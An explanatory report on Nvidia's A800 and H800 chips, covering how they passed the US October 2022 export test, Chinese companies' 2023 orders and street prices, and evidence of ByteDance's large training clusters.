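# Chinese purchases of Nvidia A800 and H800 chips before the October 2023 US export rule

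## The 2022 US limits and the two chips Nvidia designed to pass them

The A800 and H800 are artificial intelligence (AI) chips that the US company Nvidia made for customers in China from late 2022 until October 2023. They are versions of the A100 and the faster H100, which Nvidia sold elsewhere, with the same speed at AI arithmetic but slower links to other chips. Nvidia introduced them because a US export rule of October 2022 had effectively barred the sale of the originals to China. Chinese internet companies ordered large numbers of the new chips during 2023, and that October the US government barred their sale to China too.

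Many of the A800 and H800 orders that the press reported in 2023 were never delivered, so order figures don't show how many chips reached China. The totals for deliveries are mostly estimates by outside observers.

### What the chips do, and why they need fast links

An AI accelerator is a processor built to do the arithmetic of training and running AI models. It is also called an AI chip, or a GPU (graphics processing unit) after the video-game hardware it descends from. The arithmetic is mostly multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator has thousands of simple units that multiply and add at the same time, while an ordinary processor has a few dozen cores that work through varied instructions. Nvidia's A100, released in 2020, peaks at 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers.

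One such chip is still far too slow to train a large model. GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI released in 2020, took about 3 × 10²³ operations to train, which would take a single A100 about thirty years at its peak speed. The model also would not fit in the chip's memory. Its 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) take up 350 gigabytes at 16 bits each, and an A100 has at most 80 gigabytes.

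So developers connect hundreds or thousands of chips. In a common arrangement, each chip or small group of chips holds a copy of the model, processes its own portion of the training text, and calculates how the parameters should change. The copies then pool their results so that they all change in the same way, and the next step begins. A training run repeats this many thousands of times. While a chip waits for results from other chips, it does no useful arithmetic.

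Interconnect bandwidth is the amount of data a chip can exchange with other chips each second, measured in gigabytes per second (GB/s). Inside a server, which usually holds eight accelerators, Nvidia's chips exchange data over NVLink, the company's own direct link. Data travels between servers over network cables, which are several times slower. Nvidia's advertised NVLink speeds combine both directions, so 600 GB/s means 300 GB/s out and 300 GB/s in.

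### The August letter and the October rule

The restrictions began on 26 August 2022, when the US government privately told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export the A100 or the forthcoming H100 to China (including Hong Kong) or Russia. Nvidia disclosed this in a stock-market filing, quoted in WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* (2022). The requirement also covered any system containing either chip, such as Nvidia's DGX servers. *U.S. ban on Nvidia and AMD A.I. chip sales* (McGregor, 2022) reports that it put at risk about $400 million of sales that Nvidia had included in its forecast for a single quarter.

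The letter came from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that writes US export controls. It was what lawyers call an "is informed" letter. The law firm Lowenstein Sandler's *Global Trade & National Security's Trade Matters Newsletter* (2022) explains that BIS can use such a letter to require a licence for a company's exports when it sees an unacceptable risk that they will end up in military use. BIS rarely sends these letters. Nvidia's rival AMD reported a similar restriction on its own chips.

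The government soon relaxed the notice to let Nvidia make the exports it needed to finish developing the H100 and handle A100 and H100 orders through its Hong Kong facility, according to a second filing reproduced in Tom's Hardware's *U.S. Export Rules May Cost Nvidia $400 Million*. Customers in China still needed a licence.

Converge Digest's *US blocks shipments of NVIDIA’s A100* reports that the requirement in the August notice would also cover any future Nvidia chip that roughly matched the A100 in both peak performance and chip-to-chip transfer speed. A chip that matched it in only one of these would be exempt. Nvidia therefore knew the outline of the test six weeks before BIS published its rule, and the public learned of it from the company's filing of 31 August.

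The rule itself came on 7 October 2022, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022). It turned a restriction on named companies into one on any chip above a certain performance, whoever sold it. An exporter needed a licence for China if the chip met both of these conditions:

1. **Transfer speed.** The chip can exchange 600 GB/s or more with other chips, counting both directions and all of its inputs and outputs together, apart from connections to volatile memory (the working memory that empties when the power goes off).
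2. **Arithmetic.** The chip's peak operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on, come to 4,800 or more.

Multiplying by bit length puts different kinds of arithmetic on one scale. A chip can usually do twice as many operations per second on numbers half as long, so the product is the same. In BIS's example, a chip reaches 4,800 with either 600 trillion operations per second on 8-bit numbers or 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers.

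BIS used the highest speeds that a manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure, so Nvidia's own marketing figures determined whether the limits covered a chip. It counted only "dense" arithmetic, which excludes the doubled speeds that Nvidia advertises for grids with many zeros in them. The transfer-speed condition covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the speed in question, so Nvidia could not have passed it with a software slowdown that customers could reverse. The word "operation" was ambiguous, and exporters complained that they could not tell how to count operations. BIS conceded this a year later in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which replaced the test with one that has no transfer-speed condition.

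The limits on chips took effect on 21 October 2022, a date that BIS's assistant secretary confirmed in a public briefing, Kendler (2022), in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler*. They applied to foreign-made chips as well, which was essential, since Nvidia has its chips manufactured in Taiwan. For most buyers in China BIS reviewed applications under a "presumption of denial". In law this was a licence requirement and in practice a ban, as CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* observed that month. (CSIS is the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank.)

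### Why BIS included transfer speed

A limit on arithmetic alone would have covered many chips that have nothing to do with large AI models. According to CSIS, the transfer condition was meant to confine the rule to chips designed for networking in data centres and supercomputers, and to exempt those that work in a single machine, such as a games console.

The transfer-speed condition exempted Nvidia's GeForce RTX 4090, a video-game graphics card that went on sale the same month the rule was issued. The card scores about 5,300 on the arithmetic count, more than the A100, but it has no NVLink and its total transfer speed is far below 600 GB/s. An arithmetic limit of 4,800 alone would have put it under the same licence requirement as a data-centre chip. That would have fit poorly with BIS's stated wish to keep the rule narrow. Kendler told exporters that BIS had aimed only at the items of greatest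 national security concern, to disturb commerce as little as possible.

The choice also rested on a theory of AI progress. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*, a later guide to the controls, describes the assumption as performance equals quality times quantity, where quality is the power of each chip and quantity is the number that an operator can usefully connect. On that view, restricting either factor is enough to make a country fall behind, whether it has strong chips it cannot connect or weak chips that it can.

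The same guide argues that BIS put too much weight on transfer speed and failed to foresee how easily a manufacturer could get around the limit. Whether BIS overweighted transfer speed depends on how much the slower links reduced performance, which the arithmetic below can help estimate. The second criticism is hard to dispute, given how quickly Nvidia got around the limit. The guide also suggests that sellers could offer chips with "configurable" speeds and let buyers raise them afterwards, but the rule's words "programmable to have" already cover such chips.

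### The A800 and the H800

Reuters first reported the first substitute chip, the A800, on 7 November 2022, one month after the rule, in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls* (Lee, 2022). Chinese server makers were already advertising machines with the A800, and a distributor had posted specifications online that listed a chip-to-chip transfer rate of 400 GB/s, compared with 600 GB/s for the A100. Nvidia confirmed the chip and said that it met the government's test and "cannot be programmed to exceed it". An analyst consulted for the article called the A800 a repackaged A100.

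Nvidia also told Lee that the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter. Production therefore started before or at about the time BIS published the rule, whether Nvidia meant the calendar quarter, which ended in September, or its fiscal quarter, which ended in October. New chips normally take years to develop. CSIS's 2025 report *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, which draws on interviews with industry and government, explains how Nvidia had the A800 ready so soon.

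Chip manufacturing always produces some defects, so designers include spare parts and a way to shut off the ones that fail. Nvidia's chips have tiny electrical fuses that the company can blow to disable a faulty component permanently, so that it can sell the rest of the chip as a slightly lesser product. Industry sources told CSIS that Nvidia made the A800 by blowing fuses on finished A100s, which lowered the transfer speed and left the processing power unchanged. The H800 took some minor re-engineering. Officials had not known that Nvidia could do this. They had assumed that a chip that passed one half of the test and failed the other would need a normal development cycle of several years, and that Chinese customers would have to use the V100, an Nvidia chip from 2017, in the meantime.

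The H800 became public on 21 March 2023, when Nvidia confirmed it to Reuters (Nellis and Lee, 2023, *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*). An Nvidia spokesman said the cloud divisions of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it.

The table compares the four chips with the October 2022 test. The speeds are Nvidia's advertised peaks for the versions used in eight-chip servers. The third column adds the ordinary connection between the chip and the rest of its server (64 GB/s on the A100 and A800, 128 GB/s on the H100 and H800), because BIS counted all inputs and outputs.

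| Chip | NVLink speed (GB/s) | All links (GB/s) | Peak 16-bit arithmetic (trillion operations per second) | Operations × bit length | Result for China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 664 | 312 | 4,992 | Licence needed |
| A800 | 400 | 464 | 312 | 4,992 | Free to export |
| H100 | 900 | 1,028 | 989 | about 15,800 | Licence needed |
| H800 | 400 | 528 | 989 | about 15,800 | Free to export |

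The H800 was legal to sell even though its arithmetic speed was more than three times the limit BIS had set. It is about eight times as fast as the V100, which peaks at 125 trillion 16-bit operations per second. Officials had expected Chinese companies to be buying chips with about the V100's speed in 2023.

The table also shows that the A100 was only 4% above the arithmetic limit. Nvidia could have got it past the test by switching off a few arithmetic units, without changing NVLink. The H100 would have had to lose about 70% of its arithmetic performance, which no customer would have wanted. Reducing NVLink bandwidth got both chips past the test.

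The usual figure for the H800's link speed is 400 GB/s, but Data Center Dynamics' *Nvidia creates pared back H100 GPU for export to China, called H800* gives "around 300GBps", and CSIS also gives 300. The lower figure is probably a mistake. Nvidia declined to describe how the H800 differed from the H100, so reporters had to rely on a Chinese industry source, who put the transfer speed at about half the H100's, according to the version of the Reuters story carried by the Chinese chip-news site ijiwei. Half of the H100's 900 GB/s is 450, which is close to 400, while 300 is half the 600 GB/s of the older A100.

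Nvidia also cut the H800's speed on 64-bit numbers, a change unrelated to the two-part test. The chip manages about 1 trillion 64-bit operations per second, compared with the H100's 34 trillion. Scientists need 64-bit numbers to simulate weather or nuclear explosions, but AI training uses 16-bit and 8-bit numbers, so the cut barely affects it. The most likely reason for the cut is another part of the October 2022 rule, which restricted chips of any kind bound for a Chinese supercomputer. Kendler described the threshold as 100 petaflops at 64 bits (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second) within a set physical volume. Reaching that speed takes about 3,000 H100s or 100,000 H800s. The legal definition also had an alternative threshold for 32-bit arithmetic, which the cut did not address, so the supercomputer rule can't fully explain the change.

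Buyers in China acquired a mixture of chips, so analysts total their computing power in H100-equivalents. One H100-equivalent is the peak 8-bit arithmetic speed of one H100, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The A800 reaches 624 trillion and counts as 0.32, while the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100 and counts as 1. A company with 10,000 of each would have about 13,200 H100-equivalents. The unit does not measure the speed of the links between chips, which is the only difference between the H800 and the H100 that matters for AI.

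### What the slower links cost

A worked example gives an idea of the size of that difference. Suppose that eight chips in one server have each calculated 10 GB of results, and that every chip needs the sum of all eight sets. A standard method for this is the ring all-reduce. The chips form a ring, and each divides its 10 GB into eight pieces of 1.25 GB. In every round each chip passes one piece to its neighbour on one side and receives one from the other side. During the first seven rounds the chips add what they receive to their own numbers, after which each of them holds one fully summed piece. Seven more rounds carry the finished pieces around to everybody. In all, each chip sends fourteen pieces:

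`2 × 7 × 1.25 GB = 17.5 GB`

An H100 can send 450 GB/s, which is half of its 900 GB/s bandwidth because the other half is for receiving. The exchange therefore takes at least 39 milliseconds. An H800 can send 200 GB/s, so the same exchange takes at least 88 milliseconds, or 2.25 times as long.

The effect on training depends on how much of each step goes to communication. If communication takes 10% of a step on H100s, and the chips can't calculate while they exchange data, the same step takes 12.5% longer on H800s. The arithmetic takes the same time on both chips, but communication grows from 10% to 22.5% of the original step time. The A800 sends 200 GB/s where the A100 sends 300, so under the same assumptions a step takes only 5% longer on A800s than on A100s.

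Reuters reported in 2023 that the H800 would take 10% to 30% longer than Nvidia's fastest chips on some AI tasks. The result in the example is near the bottom of that range. The same calculation gives the full range if communication takes up 8% to 24% of the step on H100s. The higher share is plausible when training splits each layer of a model among the eight chips of a server, because the chips must then exchange partial results several times per layer before continuing.

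Good software can reduce this slowdown by sending the results for one layer of the model while the chip is still calculating the next. If all of the communication in the example ran alongside the arithmetic, the H800's 22.5% for communication would fit within the 90% for arithmetic, and the step would take no longer than on an H100. In real training runs, only some of the communication overlaps, and how much depends on the team's engineers. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company that trained on H800s, later put a good deal of work into this kind of overlap.

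The eight-chip example also leaves out the network between servers, which Nvidia did not slow. Servers connect to the network through separate adapters, which the A800 and H800 reach at full speed over their ordinary server connection. A typical H100 server has one adapter per chip, which carries 50 GB/s in each direction, and an H800 server can use the same adapters. So even with its reduced NVLink, an H800 sends data to a chip in its own server four times as fast as to a chip in another server.

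In a large cluster, programmers usually combine results inside each server first, which leaves each chip a 1.25 GB piece to exchange with its counterparts in other servers. With many servers, each chip then sends close to 2.5 GB over the network, which takes about 50 milliseconds on either kind of chip. The total is 89 milliseconds for the H100 and 138 for the H800, so the ratio falls from 2.25 to about 1.55. If communication is again 10% of the H100's step, the H800's step takes 5.5% longer instead of 12.5%.

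The A800's slower links held back data centres that used thousands of chips together, but mainly in the traffic inside each server. When the chip appeared, the analyst who spoke to Lee called the links a clear downgrade for such data centres, and BIS had built its test on the same intuition. But most of the 600 GB/s that BIS measured was NVLink, which in those years generally joined the eight chips of one server. The servers were connected to each other by a network that the test did not cover, so the handicap was proportionally smaller when a job was spread across many servers.

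Other evidence points to a modest handicap. In *Wafer Wars*, Patel, Xie and colleagues (2023) at the chip consultancy SemiAnalysis wrote that the two chips had kept "near identical performance in actual AI applications". They published no measurements with that remark, and "near identical" is hard to reconcile with the upper end of the Reuters range. But BIS reached a similar view when it wrote the 2023 update, finding that chips outside the original limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) connects that phrase with the chips Nvidia had designed for China.

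Buyers' behaviour may be better evidence than either opinion. CSIS, citing the news site The Information, notes that there was effectively no demand for large-scale smuggling of A100s and H100s into China while the A800 and H800 were legally on sale. If Chinese companies had found the slower links crippling, they would have had every reason to pay smugglers for the original chips, but they did so only after the legal supply ended. Former officials told CSIS that people inside the US government understood by December 2022 that continued sales would defeat the purpose of the rule. Only the A800 was on the market then, and Nvidia confirmed the much faster H800 three months later.

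## The $5 billion of orders reported in August 2023

For most of 2023 Chinese companies could buy both chips legally, and the best-known figure for their orders comes from a single newspaper story. On 9 August 2023 the Financial Times (FT) reported that four internet companies had ordered $5 billion of Nvidia chips. They were Baidu, which runs China's leading search engine; ByteDance, the owner of TikTok; Tencent, the company behind the messaging app WeChat; and the online retailer Alibaba. Today in the Markets' *China’s internet giants order $5bn of Nvidia chips to power AI ambitions* reproduces the story in full. The $5 billion is the sum of two figures that came from different people:

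- **$1 billion for 2023.** The four companies had ordered about 100,000 A800s for delivery that year, according to "multiple people familiar with the matter".
- **$4 billion for 2024.** They had also ordered further GPUs for delivery the following year, according to two people close to Nvidia. The FT did not say which model.

The story gave figures for only one company's order. Two ByteDance employees said the company had ordered almost 70,000 A800s for 2024, worth about $700 million. That order was presumably part of the $4 billion.

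Nvidia and the four companies declined to comment to the FT. An Nvidia spokesperson told Reuters, in a reply printed by the Malaysian newspaper The Sun, that internet companies and cloud providers spend billions of dollars a year on data-centre components, "often placing orders many months in advance". Nvidia gave the same answer to the Shanghai news service Yicai (Qian, 2023, *Web Giants Spend Big Each Year, Nvidia Says*). It neither confirmed nor denied the figures. If customers order many months ahead, the total on order in August 2023 is a poor guide to how many chips they had in their data centres that month.

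### Why the companies were buying

OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and within months Baidu, Alibaba and many smaller Chinese companies were building their own language models. But employees at several Chinese technology companies told the Financial Times that early in 2023 most of the internet giants had fewer than a few thousand chips suitable for training such models.

Training a model of GPT-3's size would take roughly two weeks on 2,000 A800s running at 40% of their peak. The companies wanted to do much more. ByteDance had numerous small teams working on different AI products, and Alibaba planned to connect its model to all its products, including the shopping site Taobao and the mapping app Gaode. Answering users' queries also takes computing power. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s (Ye, Kirton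 and Lin, 2023, *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*).

Some of the demand came from companies that rent computing power from Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Two people close to Alibaba told the FT that many customers had asked its cloud division for H800 capacity to build their own versions of ChatGPT.

Buyers elsewhere wanted the same chips, and waiting times grew. *A800 涨价，印证算力持续高景气* (Liu 刘, 2023), a note from the Chinese brokerage Huaxi Securities, cites a late-May press report that Nvidia's chips now took three months or more to arrive, up from about one month. Some new orders might not arrive until December. In the first five months of the year, the price in China had risen 37.5% for an A100 and 20% for an A800.

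The buying began before any news of a further ban. The Chinese business outlet LatePost reported in June that the large internet companies with cloud divisions had placed big orders since the Spring Festival in January, according to Pandaily's *ByteDance and Alibaba Place Massive GPU Orders with NVIDIA*. The FT called the buying a frenzy "fuelled by fears" of new export controls, but those fears added to a rush that was already several months old.

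### The June reports of a coming ban

The Wall Street Journal reported on 27 June 2023 that the Commerce Department was considering new restrictions on AI chips for China. The department might stop shipments by Nvidia and other chipmakers as early as July, and even the A800 would need a licence, according to the syndicated summary in NDTV's *US Considering New Restrictions On AI Chip Exports To China* (2023). Two Reuters sources expected an update to the October 2022 rule by late July and said that officials wanted to restrict the chips' computing power, as reported in South China Morning Post's *Nvidia sees permanent loss of opportunities from China export curbs*. A limit on computing power would cover the A800 and H800, since their slower links would no longer exempt them.

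Nvidia's chief financial officer, Colette Kress, responded at an investment conference the next day, saying the company knew of reports that the government might restrict both the A800 and the H800. She said that losing the Chinese market for these chips would, in the long run, mean a "permanent loss of opportunities" for US industry. But she expected no immediate material effect on Nvidia's results, because demand was so strong elsewhere. Nvidia's shares closed down 1.8% that day, and shares in the Chinese server maker Inspur fell by 10%, the Shenzhen exchange's daily limit, according to Laura He's CNN article *Nvidia says US curbs on AI chip sales to China would cause*.

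Kress's answer also shows that Chinese buyers were in a weak position. Nvidia could use the same manufacturing capacity to fill American orders, so a Chinese company that delayed its order risked losing its place to an American customer even without new US export restrictions.

Companies had another reason to order early, as experts told Qian that new export controls generally do not affect confirmed orders. A company that believed this could protect itself by committing in the summer of 2023 to chips it would not need until 2024. That would help explain why the 2024 figure in the FT story is four times the 2023 figure. However, the October 2023 rule did affect confirmed orders.

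The new rule did not come in July. BIS published it in October, so Chinese companies had more than three months between the first reports and the ban. On the day of the FT story, President Joe Biden signed an executive order restricting American investment in Chinese technology companies. Inquirer Technology's *China’s internet giants order $5 billion of Nvidia chips* (2023) mentions the executive order alongside the chip orders, but it did not restrict chip sales.

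### Street prices in the summer of 2023

Companies without a large account at Nvidia bought from distributors and dealers, who raised their prices within days of the news. An A800 on a plug-in card went from about 90,000 yuan ($12,400) in late June to about 110,000 yuan ($15,000) two weeks later, according to both Liu and Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's A800 Compute GPU Price Jumps 20% on Export Fears*.

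*Nvidia A800 Price in China Said to Raised by More Than 30%* (Li, 2023) reports similar figures from a dealer who spoke to the Chinese newspaper The Paper. Bulk buyers could get an A800 for a little over 100,000 yuan, while smaller buyers paid at least 110,000. The dealer said prices had risen 20% to 30% in about a week, and that with a ban in the news everyone was reluctant to sell.

By August a distributor had told the FT that the A800's price had risen by more than 50%, but did not say since when. If the price rose by 20% between January and May and was still at that level in late June, it started the year at about 75,000 yuan, and 110,000 yuan is 47% more than that. So the distributor may have been describing the increase since January, only part of which was caused by the June reports. The starting price is uncertain, though. Zuhair's *NVIDIA Plans to Reduce Production of A800 AI GPUs*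 puts the launch price at 100,000 yuan, which would make the increase much smaller.

The H800 cost more from the start. Servers with eight H800s sold for around 2 million yuan when they came out in early 2023, according to one source in The Standard's *New Nvidia AI chip to match Huawei on price*. That works out to 250,000 yuan (about $35,000) per chip, including a share of the rest of the server. The going price for a single H800 was also 250,000 yuan in mid-July.

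In late July, Tencent Tech News reported much higher prices, with distributors selling A800s and H800s for 250,000, 300,000 and 500,000 yuan each, according to *Four Chinese Internet Giants Said to Order $5 Billion of Nvidia Chips* (Li, 2023). In *Nvidia's AI GPUs Are Selling for up to $70,000 in China*, Shilov cited a similar list from the Chinese site MyDrivers, starting at 120,000 yuan, and presumed that the lowest price was for the A800 and the highest for the H800. Shilov advised readers to treat the figures with caution because Nvidia does not comment on prices.

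The US reseller CDW listed an H800 card at $30,603, as Shilov notes. China's 13% value-added tax would bring that to about $34,600, or close to 250,000 yuan. The Chinese quote of 250,000 yuan therefore looks like an ordinary retail price, if the Chinese quotes included tax, and the quote of 500,000 yuan is about double that. At 500,000 yuan each, the eight chips for one server would have cost 4 million yuan, twice the launch price of the whole server.

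#### Why large customers paid less

The FT's figures for the four internet companies come to $10,000 per A800, while dealers were asking about $15,000. Tax could explain some of the difference, and one would expect the rest because these were two separate markets.

Large companies dealt directly with Nvidia and agreed on quantities months before delivery. Dealers sold small lots from stock to buyers who needed chips quickly or had no other way to get them. According to Tencent Tech News, even major internet companies relied on their existing relationships with Nvidia to build up stocks, and an industry insider said it mattered whether a customer negotiated with Nvidia's China office or with its chief executive, Jensen Huang. The highest quotes are especially weak evidence because a dealer who expects the price to rise and would rather keep the chip can ask for any amount, and no press report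 shows how many chips were sold at 500,000 yuan.

Black-market prices are a check on the $10,000 figure. In June, two vendors in Shenzhen's electronics district offered Ye and colleagues smuggled A100s for $20,000 each, "double the usual price". The usual price of an A100 was therefore about $10,000, the same as the four companies' average for the A800, so the companies were apparently paying the normal A100 price for a chip with slower links. The smugglers' customers were mostly app developers, start-ups, researchers and gamers wanting a handful of cards, while companies like Tencent and Alibaba bought the legal chips in bulk.

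### The reported shift from the A800 to the H800

In mid-July, several technology sites reported that Nvidia planned to make fewer A800s so that Chinese customers would buy the H800 instead. TechPowerUp's *Report Suggests NVIDIA Prioritizing H800 GPU Production For Chinese AI Market* (2023) says that most companies seemed to prefer the A800, at about 100,000 yuan, to the H800, at 250,000, although the largest buyers bought both. Limiting the supply of A800s could push customers who needed many chips towards the more expensive H800.

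The evidence for this plan is thin, and no named person at Nvidia confirmed it. TechPowerUp and Zuhair both relied on MyDrivers, and Zuhair added that the reason for the move was unconfirmed. The Taiwanese trade paper DigiTimes also attributed the plan to Chinese media, and its headline called the cut in A800 shipments a rumour (Liang, in *Nvidia H800 under spotlight*).

Some shift from the A800 to the H800 would have made sense even without a plan to squeeze customers. The A800 was a version of a 2020 chip, and Nvidia was moving its whole business to the H100 generation. The two generations came off different production lines, so Nvidia could not turn A800 silicon into H800s. But both went through the same packaging process, which joins a chip to its memory, and packaging capacity was short throughout 2023. At Chinese street prices, each packaging slot brought in about two and a half times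 as much when used for an H800 as for an A800.

The H800 cost more per chip, but it does 3.2 times as much 16-bit arithmetic as the A800, so at those prices the same amount of arithmetic cost about 20% less on the H800. Some buyers may still have had good reasons to choose the A800. The H800 calculates faster, but its NVLink is no faster than the A800's, so it spends a larger share of its time waiting for data.

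Nvidia may have reduced A800 production that summer, but it kept taking orders for the chip. The FT reported in August that ByteDance was expecting almost 70,000 A800s in 2024.

### What the order figures can support

The $1 billion for 2023 is the more reliable of the two FT figures because it implies a plausible price per chip. Divided by 100,000 chips, it comes to $10,000 each, which matches both the price implied by the ByteDance order for 2024 and the usual A100 price in the Reuters report. That is far too low for an H800 or a complete server, so the $1 billion covers only A800 chips. Data Center Dynamics wrote that the chips due in 2023 "includes about 100,000 A800 processors", which suggests that the total also covered other models, but 100,000 A800s at $10,000 each account for the full amount.

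The four companies therefore spent more than $1 billion with Nvidia in 2023, since the same FT story describes H800s already in use at Tencent and thousands more delivered to Alibaba. Nvidia's accounts also suggest this. Qian reports that the company's Data Center revenue was $4.3 billion in the first quarter of its financial year, and that China usually provided 20% to 25% of that revenue. That is roughly $1 billion per quarter from China, about the value of the A800 order for all of 2023, although it includes networking equipment and sales to many other customers.

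LatePost's June report is easy to confuse with the FT's because it contains the same round numbers. It attributed to ByteDance alone more than $1 billion of orders in 2023 and 100,000 chips of two types, some of which had not yet arrived. The FT's 100,000 covers four companies and one type. The two sets of chips differ but overlap, so adding the figures would count some chips twice.

The FT did not report how many of the 100,000 A800s each of the four companies ordered. The story gives no basis for assuming an equal split of 25,000 each, and ByteDance's large order for 2024 suggests that the companies were buying on very different scales. The FT also did not report how many of the chips Nvidia had delivered by August. If all 100,000 arrived, they added about 32,000 H100-equivalents to the four companies' computing power.

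The $4 billion for 2024 is harder to convert into a number of chips because the FT did not name the model. The table shows how many chips it would buy under three assumptions, with the A800 at the FT's price of $10,000 and the H800 at $35,000, its price per chip in an eight-chip server.

| What the companies ordered for 2024 | Chips | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Only A800s | 400,000 | 128,000 |
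| Only H800s | about 114,000 | about 114,000 |
| 70,000 A800s, the rest H800s | about 164,000 | about 117,000 |

The number of chips varies by a factor of 3.5, but the total computing power hardly changes because the H800's higher price roughly matched its higher speed. The figures in the H800 rows are probably too low, since large customers probably paid less than $35,000 per chip. At $25,000 each, the same money would buy 160,000 H800s.

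None of these chips had been delivered by August 2023. The companies that the FT said had "purchased" them had placed orders for delivery the following year, which a new export rule could block. At the end of October, the Wall Street Journal reported that Alibaba, ByteDance, Baidu and other Chinese companies had ordered more than $5 billion of chips for 2024 (Fortune, 2023). That figure covers 2024 alone, whereas the FT's $5 billion includes the A800s due in 2023. By the time the Journal's story appeared, the new rule already covered both the A800 and the H800.

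## What ByteDance, Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu each acquired

The FT's $5 billion figure covered the combined orders of four companies, so it doesn't show what each had in its data centres. Much of the evidence for that comes from the companies themselves. ByteDance engineers described their training system in a technical paper. Tencent, Alibaba and Baidu, which are publicly traded, told investors in November 2023, a month after the ban, how it would affect them. None of the four said in these statements how many A800s or H800s it had, so press reports still matter, though their quality varies a lot.

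### ByteDance's reported $1 billion of orders

On 14 June 2023, eight weeks before the FT story, TechNode (2023) reported that ByteDance had ordered more than $1 billion of Nvidia GPUs since the start of the year. The news came from LatePost, and Pandaily published the fullest English account. On 19 June the chip-news site ijiwei carried Yuan's summary, *Chinese tech giant ByteDance places over $1 billion GPU orders with NVIDIA*, which credited both LatePost and Pandaily. Tom's Hardware's *China's ByteDance Has Gobbled Up $1 Billion of Nvidia GPUs for AI* (2023) attributed the figure to "Jitwei", evidently ijiwei, and did not mention LatePost.

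All four articles trace back to LatePost, so they don't independently confirm the order. The number of chips came from one person, whom LatePost described as close to Nvidia. The claim also became stronger as outlets repeated it. Pandaily wrote that ByteDance's orders for 2023 might approach the number of commercial GPUs that Nvidia sold in all of China in 2022, while Tom's Hardware wrote that ByteDance had already matched the entire Chinese market of 2022 in dollar terms.

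LatePost's source put the number of chips at 100,000, a mixture of A100s and H800s. Pandaily wrote that ByteDance had "so far received" this many, "including both delivered and pending orders". Pending orders can't already have been received, so 100,000 was probably the total of chips delivered and chips still on order. Few of the H800s can have arrived by June, since Nvidia only began producing them in March.

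The two numbers in the report are a check on each other. Pandaily gives a price of $10,000 for an A100 and $36,000 for an H100, and says the Chinese versions cost slightly less. With an H800 at $35,000, and *h* as the number of H800s among the 100,000 chips, the cost is:

`$10,000 × (100,000 − h) + $35,000 × h = $1 billion + $25,000 × h`

The A100s alone would use up the whole $1 billion, and every H800 in place of an A100 adds $25,000.

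| H800s among the 100,000 chips | Total cost | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1 billion | about 32,000 |
| 10,000 | $1.25 billion | about 39,000 |
| 50,000 | $2.25 billion | about 66,000 |
| All | $3.5 billion | 100,000 |

LatePost's figure was "over" $1 billion, and Nvidia gave discounts on large orders, so the total could include some H800s. With 30% off both prices, $1 billion would buy about 83,000 A100s and 17,000 H800s. The total is therefore consistent with 100,000 chips only if most were in the cheaper A100 class. Reading the report as 100,000 H800s overstates ByteDance's computing power about threefold.

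This test is valid only if the money and the chips cover the same period, and they may not. The $1 billion was for orders placed in 2023, while "so far" suggests that the chip count is a running total that could include A100s from earlier years. In that case, ByteDance could have spent the whole $1 billion on about 29,000 H800s and already owned the other 71,000 chips. Tom's Hardware treated the two figures as one order averaging $10,000 per chip, but noted that it was unclear whether the $1 billion referred to deliveries or only to orders.

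LatePost also mentioned a second large buyer, a company with a cloud division, that had ordered at least 1 billion yuan (about $140 million) of GPUs. That is enough for about 14,000 chips at the A100 price or 4,000 H800s. LatePost did not name the company, so the order can't be attributed to Tencent, Alibaba or Baidu.

#### How ByteDance could be buying A100s in 2023

The report about 2023 orders oddly includes A100s, which Nvidia had needed a licence to send to China since August 2022. Tom's Hardware said ByteDance had ordered them before the restriction, but the restriction applied immediately, so Nvidia would still have needed a licence to deliver them.

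Nvidia's permission to handle A100 orders through Hong Kong doesn't explain the purchases either. It lasted until 1 September 2023, according to the filing quoted in PC Gamer's *US orders Nvidia to halt sale of $400M worth of GPUs*, but sales to customers in China still needed a licence, and there is no sign that ByteDance's purchases had one. The permission would have helped ByteDance only with chips for use outside China, such as in the data centres from which it runs TikTok.

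That leaves two simpler explanations. Some of the chips may have been A100s that Nvidia delivered before the ban and that LatePost's source included in the total. Others were probably A800s described as A100s. The A800 cost about as much as the A100 and was the only A100-class chip that Nvidia could freely sell to buyers in China in 2023. ByteDance's order for 2024 was also for A800s.

### ByteDance's 12,288-chip training job

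ByteDance is private and holds no earnings calls, so the best evidence of the GPUs it had running is an engineering paper. *MegaScale* (Jiang, Lin et al., 2024), by a team from ByteDance and Peking University, describes the software ByteDance uses to train language models on more than 10,000 GPUs at a time. In the largest test, a single job ran on 12,288 GPUs across 1,536 servers of eight.

The model had 175 billion parameters, the same number as GPT-3. At the measured speed, ByteDance could train it on 300 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) in 1.75 days. The chips averaged 55.2% of their peak speed on the arithmetic that the model needs, compared with 41.2% using Megatron-LM, the open-source training software on which ByteDance had built its own.

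A paper on ByteDance's training system reports that in September 2023 the company's largest cluster for training language models contained "more than 10,000 NVIDIA Ampere GPUs". Nvidia's Ampere generation includes both the A100 and the A800, and the paper does not specify which of them ByteDance used. Its performance figures are consistent with either chip. The system sustained 566.5 petaflops on 3,072 GPUs at 59.1% of peak, which implies a peak of 312 trillion operations per second for each GPU, the advertised speed of both the A100 and the A800.

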